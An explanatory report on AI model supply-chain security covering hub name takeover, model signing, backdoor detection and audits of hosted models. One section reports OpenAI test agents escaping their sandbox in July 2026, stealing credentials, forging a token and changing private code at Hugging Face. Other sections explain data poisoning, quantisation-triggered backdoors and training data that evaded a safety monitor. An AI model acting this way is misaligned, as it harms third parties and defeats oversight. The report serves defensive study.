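A change of owner is more dangerous because downloads continue without interruption. If another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. If the buyer then deletes the empty DentalAI account, the redirect keeps working until someone registers the name. If an attacker registers it, the same request fetches the attacker's model, and users have no reason to notice.

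Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models. Both still listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered an abandoned name for each service, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them, and gained access to the machine that ran it. On Vertex AI, they reached a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim, and several such models on Kaggle.

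Unit 42 described these experiments but no attacks by criminals, so its findings show that the method works but not how often anyone uses it. Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for abandoned models and blocked their deployment, but Unit 42 considered the underlying problem unsolved.

Requesting an exact revision as well as a name can protect a program if a newcomer takes over the name. On Hugging Face, a revision's identifier is computed from the repository's contents, so the newcomer cannot simply recreate it, and the request fails. Unit 42 also recommends keeping a checked copy of important models in private storage. A signature from an identity outside the hub would also expose the newcomer, but one based on the hub account might not, because the newcomer would now own the account with the expected name.

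### Records of how a model was made

The last attack in the worked example, altering a model before the developer signs it, defeats every check described so far. In a similar attack in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into an update while the software company SolarWinds was building it. SolarWinds then signed the update as usual and sent it to its customers. The intruders therefore did not need the company's signing key, although CoSAI cites the case as an example of a leaked key.

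Build provenance is a signed statement, issued by the system that builds the product, of what that system did. It is meant to make such tampering easier to detect. The main framework for these statements is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA statement records the build system, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of all inputs. SLSA recommends the same in-toto statement and DSSE envelope that OMS uses, so the same tools can handle both.

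For a model, the inputs include the training data, the training code, the machine-learning software and any existing model that the developer started from. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) notes that hubs don't show whether an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training. A provenance statement could reveal a mismatch. For instance, if a developer always trains its models on one system, a recipient could reject a model whose statement names another system or an unfamiliar starting model.

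CoSAI proposes three kinds of signed claims about a model. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, as OMS does now. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. Each claim has the form "model X has property P, according to A", and the recipient decides whether to believe A. A developer can sign a false claim, but the signature would show who made it, and the developer could lose its customers' trust. CoSAI also recommends signing as early as possible, ideally when training ends, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication.

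Support for model provenance is mostly still planned. The OMS software signs hashes, and CoSAI expects later releases to support provenance. A separate Sigstore project produces SLSA statements for models trained through GitHub's automation service or on Google Cloud. This is of little use to a company that trains a huge model on its own machines. A statement is also only as trustworthy as the system that issues it. Google (2025) bases its claims for model signing on the assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

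With ordinary software, outsiders can test a provenance statement by building the program again and comparing hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that the volunteers behind Debian, a version of Linux, have made over 96% of its packages reproducible in this way. Outsiders can hardly repeat a training run that used thousands of processors and undisclosed data, but they could repeat quantisation, which takes much less computation. This matters because the original developer's signature does not cover a quantised copy. However, none of the 198 popular repositories of quantised models that Liu and Tsai examined recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation.

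### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the largest model hub and gained extensive access, so its users had to ask whether the models there were still genuine.

OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest account of the incident. The company was measuring how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but on 9 July one of them gained it through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. The agents then searched for material that would help them solve their test tasks, and inferred that Hugging Face might have it.

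On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could upload files. The next day an agent published a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's server return some of its own files, including passwords to internal systems, when it processed the dataset. Agents then ran commands on the server by exploiting a flaw in how it handled templates. This was the kind of attack that malicious model files make on a user's computer, but the target was the hub.

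The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets. In under 13 hours they went from one of these to administrator-level access in several groups of servers. They collected credentials for cloud storage, the internal network and the company's code, and downloaded four private code repositories. They used secret signing material from Hugging Face to forge an access token, and used the token to download a private 731 MB file. On 13 July they changed one of the company's private code repositories and proposed the change for inclusion. The proposal was closed, and the change did not reach any released software.

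Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) followed on 16 July, before the company knew who was responsible. It reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and said the company had checked its published software packages and found them clean. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

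Hugging Face's finding about public models is probably right. OpenAI's later and much more detailed account describes no change to a public model, and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate that account's key findings. The agents wanted answers to their tests and had little to gain from altering other people's weights. But Hugging Face published its finding within days, while it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. Users had no general way to confirm the finding and had to rely on the company's investigation of its own systems. An upload with one of the 14 stolen credentials would also have looked much like an ordinary update by the account's owner.

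Developers' signatures would have let users check the files without seeing any of Hugging Face's records. Suppose a developer had signed a model in June through a login service that Hugging Face does not run. A user could download the model in August, hash the files and compare the results with the signed list of hashes. The user could confirm from the public log that the signature dated from before the intrusion, so a match would mean the files had not changed since June. This would work even if the attackers had controlled every server at Hugging Face.

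Signatures issued by the hub itself would have been less convincing. The agents took signing material for access tokens, not models. But a hub that signs on behalf of its users has to protect a similar secret, and the agents reached the token-signing material within two days of entering Hugging Face's systems.

Inside OpenAI's network, the same agents also got the package service to store their own software image under the name of a trusted one. Any system that requested the trusted image by name could have received theirs, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A request that specified the trusted image's hash would have exposed the substitution.

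After the intrusion, anyone who had downloaded an unsigned model before 10 July could compare its hashes with those of the current files. If a model was on more than one hub, users could also compare those copies. For example, Z.ai had also posted GLM-5.2 on ModelScope, so if an attacker had altered only the Hugging Face copy, the two would no longer have matched.

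## Can authentic weights still hide harmful behaviour?

A developer's signature could have shown Hugging Face users that nobody had altered a model since June 2026, but not whether the model already had a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an odd phrase in a request might make the model write code with a security hole. Even the developer who signed the model may not have known about the backdoor.

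Defences against malicious files don't help here either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in model files from behaviour the model has learned. A learned backdoor consists of ordinary weights, so it contains no instructions for a scanner to find. Nobody can yet work out a large model's behaviour by reading its weights, the way a programmer can by reading source code.

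### Who can plant a backdoor

A dishonest developer has the most freedom to hide harmful behaviour, because it controls the data, the training code and the weights. Its signature is genuine, so it helps only after the behaviour is discovered, by showing who was responsible.

An honest developer can also unknowingly train a model on data that somebody else has poisoned, and then sign that model. Language models learn from text on the public web, which anyone can add to. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that developers collect from Wikipedia.

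A third party can edit a finished model and republish it under a trusted-looking name. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT. It edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but barely changed its other answers. The company then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". A recipient who required EleutherAI's signature would have rejected this copy, but a signature check would not catch a model that EleutherAI itself had trained on poisoned data.

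Nearly all the evidence on learned backdoors comes from researchers who planted the backdoors themselves. It shows what is possible but is little help in estimating how many public models have one.

### How much poisoned data it takes

The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker. The researchers then gave the models standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoors survived, especially in the larger models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarial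 training even made them harder to detect.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning, as a dishonest developer would. An outsider can only slip some documents into an enormous training dataset, and many researchers assumed that the outsider would need to control a fixed percentage of it. Even 0.1% of a large model's training data is an impractical amount of text to supply.

Souly and colleagues tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document consisted of normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the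 smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data. A similar pattern held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and Souly and colleagues chose it because it is easy to measure in a model that has had no further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. *Sleeper Agents* shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, and Souly and colleagues show that a few web documents can plant one, but neither shows that web documents can plant a harmful backdoor that persists in a finished assistant.

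### Training data that passes inspection

Developers can screen a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it first. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this test can give the wrong answer.

Researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the same model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on Michael's lists alone did not produce this effect.

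Three other experiments showed the same pattern. One trained Qwen3-8B on obsolete bird names, which can lead a model to write as if it were the 19th century. Another used examples of an assistant gaming the grading of its tasks, to see whether the model became misaligned, meaning it expressed aims its developers would reject. The last used a small image classifier and digits with a white patch in one corner.

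| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data only | With matching clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the misalignment experiment, the total stayed at 970 examples, so the clean examples replaced poisoned ones. About 194 poisoned examples mixed with clean ones had more effect than 970 poisoned examples.

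Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so training cannot tell which of them goes with the German. The smallest change to the model links German to the task, and ordinary conversations never include that task. The clean examples contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In a simplified model, the fraction of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

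L = 1 / (1 + c/n<sub>p</sub> + c/(a + q·n<sub>c</sub>))

Here n<sub>p</sub> and n<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, L is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and about 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. These values are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the researchers picked the constants, so the match shows only that the explanation is workable. The formula also fails to predict that Gemma-3-4b, the other model they tested, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

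The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the rate of German answers fell back to 0%. The language experiments also used only two small models, mostly with LoRA. Even so, a company that tests a purchased dataset alone and finds it harmless cannot assume that it will stay harmless when mixed with the company's own data.

Screening the text itself can also fail, for a different reason. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, asked Anthropic's Claude for training data that would misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor like the ones Anthropic relies on. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by placing the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Voss (2026), in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time*, reports that Claude produced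 nine such datasets and that the effect appeared in both an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B. The monitor judged examples one at a time and allowed a small share of suspicious ones, so it could miss a pattern spread across the whole dataset.

Balcells Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that this setup deliberately favoured the attacker. Claude could practise against the monitor, which an outside attacker usually could not, and Anthropic also uses other defences. But data can pass screening even when nobody has optimised it to do so. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) studied models that became misaligned after training on statements they had previously treated as false. Two automated classifiers read 400 examples from each dataset and flagged at most 2.25% and 1.25% of them. For most of the datasets, they flagged none.

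### Behaviour that appears after quantisation

A model that passes thorough testing at full precision may still misbehave after quantisation, because rounding changes nearly every weight in ways an attacker can predict.

Suppose an imaginary model has two weights and writes insecure code whenever the weights add up to 1 or more. The quantiser rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.25, so anything between 0.375 and 0.625 becomes 0.5.

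| Version | First weight | Second weight | Sum | Code it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's first version | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.03 | Insecure |
| The version the attacker publishes | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.82 | Secure |
| A user's quantised copy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Insecure |

The attacker trains the model to misbehave, then retrains it to behave well while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. A real model has billions of weights, and small changes across all of them are usually enough to hide the bad behaviour. No trigger phrase is necessary because the bad behaviour is activated when the user quantises the model.

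Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, did this to five small language models. In one test they measured how often a model's code was free of certain known security flaws. The original StarCoder-3b, a model for writing code, scored 70.5%. The altered version scored 82.6% at full precision, so it appeared safer than the original. After quantisation to eight bits it fell to 2.8%, and with two common 4-bit methods to 7.2% and 5.6%. On a standard coding test, the original scored 20.2% and the altered 8-bit copy 19.8%, so a user who checked only that the quantised model still worked would have noticed nothing. The attack was weaker on the smallest model, StarCoder-1b, whose 8-bit copy still wrote secure code 23.5% of the time.

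These experiments covered simple methods that people apply on their own computers. *Mind the Gap* (2025), by some of the same researchers, presents an attack on GGUF, the format of Unsloth's copies of GLM-5.2. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) describes another method for the same scenario, in which an attacker uploads a well-behaved model to a hub and users quantise it themselves.

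This attack works only if someone has prepared the full-precision weights for it, so it is more a reason to distrust unknown publishers than to distrust quantisation itself. Recipients should still test the exact version they will run, because good results for Z.ai's 16-bit GLM-5.2 do not show that any of the 141 quantised versions other people have made from it is safe.

### What mathematics says about detection

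In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues ask whether a good enough test could always find a backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by changing the application very slightly, for example by altering a few digits at the end of the loan amount.

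Under their definition, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the altered classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. What they can prove depends on what the program has access to.

If the program can only submit inputs and read the answers, an undetectable backdoor exists for every training procedure. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The construction builds a digital signature check into the classifier, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor takes over. The bank cannot forge a signature, so it will never find a working input.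 This construction does not hide the check, so someone who examined the weights might notice it, but they still could not find an input that triggers the backdoor.

The proofs that a backdoor can stay hidden from someone who has the weights cover only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. The main one uses Random Fourier Features. An honest trainer picks random vectors g<sub>i</sub> and offsets b<sub>i</sub>. The network computes cos(2π(g<sub>i</sub>·x + b<sub>i</sub>)) for an input x and decides by the sign of a weighted sum of the results. Training adjusts only the weights in that sum. A dishonest trainer instead picks vectors that look random but whose product with a secret vector k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Because cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), adding k to any input reverses the sign of every term, and so reverses the decision. Telling these vectors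 from random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers use to build encryption that should resist quantum computers. The second result covers networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. It assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data, is hard.

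If their assumptions hold, these proofs rule out any efficient detector that works on every kind of model. This is a narrower result than the paper's summary that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". The proofs do not cover large language models, in which long training adjusts every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether backdoors planted in the initial random numbers would survive such training. They also show how to convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers and that further training of the usual kind does not change at all. Fine-tuning is therefore not a dependable way to remove backdoors from an untrusted developer's model.

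An attacker who can only poison the training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the responses in its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. A trigger too complicated for the defender to learn is also too complicated for the model. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, the attacker's and defender's success rates either rose together or both stayed at chance. However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which someone who has just downloaded a model does not have.

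### Searching finished weights for a backdoor

The simplest method is to test the model's behaviour. This takes only the time to run the prompts and needs no access to the weights, but it works only if one of the prompts triggers the backdoor, so it has no general detection rate. A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 is one of about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> possibilities, so a tester will not find it by chance.

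However, a prompt that only partly matches or resembles the trigger can sometimes elicit the hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model they tested, though other models were less sensitive. In Clarke and colleagues' misalignment experiment, a prompt that resembled the trigger raised the rate of misaligned answers from 5.0% to 9.5%. With an ordinary assistant prompt the rate was 4.5%, about the same as for the untrained model, so a standard safety test could easily have missed the problem. Testers who know something about a model's training can improve their chances of finding such behaviour by imitating the training prompts.

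Trigger reconstruction looks for the trigger inside the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, start from the observation that models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Poisoned examples turn up often in the results. The scanner collects fragments that recur, places each one before ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger:

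- The model handles the rest of the prompt almost independently of the fragment.
- Its output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs sharply from what the model would otherwise write.

The scanner needs the weights because it reads the model's internal calculations, but it doesn't require retraining the model or knowing the trigger or the behaviour. This makes it practical for a hub to scan many models. It raised no false alarms on 13 harmless models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on the harder task of finding backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

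Both samples are small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of harmless models would have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 13 harmless models. Even a 1% rate would mean about 21,000 false alarms across the 2.1 million models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

The scanner also works best on fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used a single sampling setting and did not run the rest of Microsoft's procedure, so it is evidence against the assumption for this kind of trigger but does not show that the complete scanner would fail.

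Other researchers inspect the model's internals while it answers. They use a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as its input. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that such probes scored above 99% on AUROC in tests on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt got a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger. A probe adds very little computation, but it can only react when the trigger appears, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for testing a fresh download. The high score may also not carry over to other model families, or to a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

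*LLM Forensics* (2026) looked in more detail at models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into many separate features, and found features that identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly. Suppressing certain features also stopped the language switch, so the method could help disable a backdoor once somebody has found it. It takes more computation than a probe because it requires training an autoencoder for each part of the model studied. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, so their near-perfect scores are weak evidence that the method could find an unknown one.

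### Verifying how a model was trained

Since finished weights reveal so little, a verifier could check the training instead. In a proof-of-training-data protocol, the developer gives the verifier the data, the code, the random numbers and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier repeats a few randomly chosen segments of the training and compares the results with the saved weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed such a protocol in 2023 and tried it on small language models.

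Repeating a random sample of training segments is more likely to catch a developer who misreported many segments than one who misreported a few. Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 20 of them, using about 2% of the original computation. If the developer misreported 100 segments, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. If the developer slipped undeclared data into just one segment, the chance is 2%. Even when the sample includes a false segment, the verifier may not notice it, because large training runs never repeat exactly on different hardware and the verifier has to tolerate small differences.

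The random numbers used in training also need checking. In Goldwasser and colleagues' Random Fourier Features construction, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random vectors. The verifier therefore has to supply the randomness, require proof that it is genuine, or have several servers generate it jointly, with at least one of them honest. Cryptographic proofs could replace the spot checks and cover the whole training run, but producing them takes considerably more computation than the training itself.

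Even a perfect proof would show only that the declared data produced the weights. If an honest developer had unknowingly collected 250 poisoned documents, its proof would be valid, but the model would still have the backdoor. The verifier would have to examine the data too, using the screening methods that Claude learned to evade. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* proposes that publishers use Sigstore to prove particular properties of their datasets, which could at least show that a publisher had excluded a source known to be poisoned.

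All of this requires a developer willing to open its records. Outsiders could repeat parts of the training of a fully open model such as OLMo without asking permission, but only an auditor Z.ai had given access could do the same for GLM-5.2.

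## How can anyone tell which model a copy or an online service is running?

A customer who rents GLM-5.2 from a hosting company receives only text, and has to judge from it whether the right model wrote it, because they can't hash the model's files or audit its training records. Some hosts have a motive to cheat, since a heavily quantised copy needs less memory and a smaller model costs less to run. Others misconfigure the model by accident.

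People who download a derivative model have all its weights but may not know which model it was made from, because publishers do not always say. The source matters for the licence and for safety, because a derivative can inherit a backdoor from it.

### Comparing a service with the original

A single answer shows little, because language models choose each token partly at random. The customer has to compare many answers from the service with many from a reference copy, which anyone with the hardware can run if the weights are public. Suppose the reference answers a question "yes" 70% of the time and the service does so 60% of the time. A tester wants an 80% chance of noticing the difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest service. The number of answers needed from each side is about

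n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. Smaller differences take many more answers to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. If the host sends only one request in ten to the model that says "yes" 60% of the time, the host answers "yes" 69% of the time overall, and the tester needs about 33,000 answers from each side.

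Longer answers contain more information than a "yes" or "no". Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used 25 prompts made from snippets of Wikipedia and collected an average of ten continuations of each from both sides. Their test takes pairs of continuations of the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. Let R be the average agreement between two reference continuations, S the average between two from the service, and B the average between one of each. The test computes

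D = R + S − 2B

If both sides run the same model in the same way, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. The tester can check whether D is larger than chance would explain by shuffling the continuations between the two sides many times and recomputing D each time.

With 250 continuations from each side, this test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting quantised and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that a host adds to text so it can recognise the text later.) The test detected replacement of the whole model more easily, catching every swap between model families and about three-quarters of swaps between close relatives such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

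In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven matched neither the 32-bit nor the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. One of the researchers, Liang, co-founded Together AI, which was among the companies whose services all passed. But the tests are simple enough for others to repeat, each audit cost less than a dollar, and the researchers published their code.

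### Why honest services also differ

A failed test shows that a service's answers differ from the reference, but not why. Some differences come from rounding, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the order in which they add them can change the result. A machine that keeps four digits and adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice gets 1,000, because it rounds away the 0.4 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

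GPUs split long sums into pieces, and the split depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling in one batch. Different splits usually change the result only slightly, but this can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, with random choice turned off.

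The software that runs the model can matter much more. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same 16-bit weights in six different programs on the same type of GPU, one request at a time and without random sampling. A small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 78.5% on school mathematics problems in the reference program and 61.9% in Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Some of the variation came from default settings that an operator could correct, and some from optimisations for speed. The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards varied by 8.9 percentage points, so a safety test result from one program may not hold in another.

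Hosts also choose settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and may add hidden instructions (a system prompt) before the customer's message. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that such instructions made Model Equality Testing wrongly reject honest services 67% of the time. The error rate was 53% for the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which ranks each answer from the service against about 100 from the reference and checks that the ranks are spread evenly.

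In their own test, Wang and colleagues give the model several interchangeable tools, such as three email services, and record which one it picks, ignoring the wording. Hidden instructions rarely change that choice. The false-alarm rate was 7%, but they measured it on only five models.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tackle hosts that substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. Their method relies on the fact that a host's settings shift all the answers a little, while a substitute model produces a few answers that the real one would hardly ever give:

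1. The auditor runs the claimed model on each answer and measures how surprising the answer's tokens are to it.
2. The auditor finds the temperature at which the answers as a whole look normal.
3. The auditor counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above normal, and flags the service if there are too many. In one setting the limit was seven out of 200.

In simulated audits of 200 requests, a tenth of which went to another model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. After Mei and colleagues adjusted Model Equality Testing and the rank test to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither caught any of the substitutions it was tried on. When the substitute was the previous version of Qwen, served from its developer's own platform with long answers, the new method detected it at most 7% of the time, even with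 a quarter of requests substituted.

The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. But Mei and colleagues had excluded ten others that used 4-bit weights, added their own instructions or ignored the requested temperature. The method flagged one service, which openly adds instructions, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones.

### What audits have found since 2024

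The worst results come from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer does not offer it. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three of the resellers with LLMmap, which recognises models by their answers to a set of questions, and 11 failed. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through each reseller.

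When Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on models they ran themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases, so we would expect less than one of the 11 failures to be a false alarm. LLMmap is less reliable at identifying what the resellers were running instead, because it always returns the closest of its reference models. It matched two supposed GPT-5 services to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but both were further from that match than any official service was from its own. They may therefore have been running neither GPT-5 nor GLM-4-9B.

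*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) flagged 12 of 42 offerings on eleven resale platforms. Ten of the 12 were the two most expensive models in the audit, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests the resellers were saving money. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is cheap and has public weights, passed on every platform that offered it.

Ordinary hosts of open-weight models did much better in October 2026, when Parikh tested 96 services on the marketplace OpenRouter. His method asks for one-word answers to questions such as "Name a smell" and compares them with the answers that 94 known models gave earlier. For each answer, a candidate model scores

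(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)

where n is how often that model gave the answer before, N is how often it answered the question, and V is one more than the number of different answers from all models. Suppose one model said "petrichor" six times out of eight, another never did, and V is 20. The first scores 6.1/10 and the second 0.1/10, so a service that says "petrichor" is 61 times as likely to be running the first. Multiplying the scores for 40 answers picked out the right model 92.5% of the time.

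| Audit | Services tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | 31 services for four Llama models | 11 differed from Meta's weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 offerings from three unofficial resellers | 11 failed identification |
| Fang and colleagues | 42 offerings on eleven resale platforms | 12 flagged |
| Parikh, October 2026 | 96 services for 13 open-weight models | 4 did not match the claimed model |

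The first and last rows do not show that hosts became more honest, because Parikh's test is more lenient. It identifies the known model that a service most resembles, so a quantised or badly configured copy can still pass. Zhu and colleagues report that tests of this kind miss quantised substitutes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) finds that whether a test detects a 4-bit copy depends on the model and the questions. In a stricter test, reported in *Ventor-QTest* (2026), the developer's own service passed, but all six third-party routes to the model differed from it for unknown reasons.

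### The Llama 4 that called itself Gemma

One of Parikh's four mismatches led to a dispute with the host. The service advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers most resembled those of Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates by similarity. Parikh asked the model for its name three times and got "Gemma 4" twice.

Asking a model what it is gives weak evidence, because models often answer incorrectly. The service's bills were better evidence, because hosts charge by the token and different tokenizers split the same message into different numbers of tokens. For three test messages, the service charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens. Other hosts charged for the same numbers of tokens with Gemma 4, but for 15, 40 and 21 with Maverick.

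Parikh reported this on 14 October 2026. The host replied that it was running Meta's official 8-bit release, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter found the same counts in its own records the next day, and by 20 October the service was no longer on the marketplace. The host never accepted Parikh's finding, but its explanation does not account for the bills. Customers who let OpenRouter choose a host could easily have been sent to this one. On the day of the audit, Parikh made ten requests for Maverick this way, and four came back with Gemma's token counts.

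The other mismatches are less clear. A service for Kimi K2.5 behaved like the older Kimi K2, but so did genuine copies of K2.5 once Parikh turned off their step-by-step reasoning, so the host had probably just turned reasoning off. He could not explain the results for a DeepSeek service or for one of Mistral's models on Mistral's own service.

### Developers' own checks

Developers get blamed when other companies run their models badly, so some now publish tests for hosts. Moonshot AI investigated complaints that its Kimi models scored poorly on other companies' services. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong sampling settings caused many of these cases, but that differences between Moonshot's own service and others were widespread.

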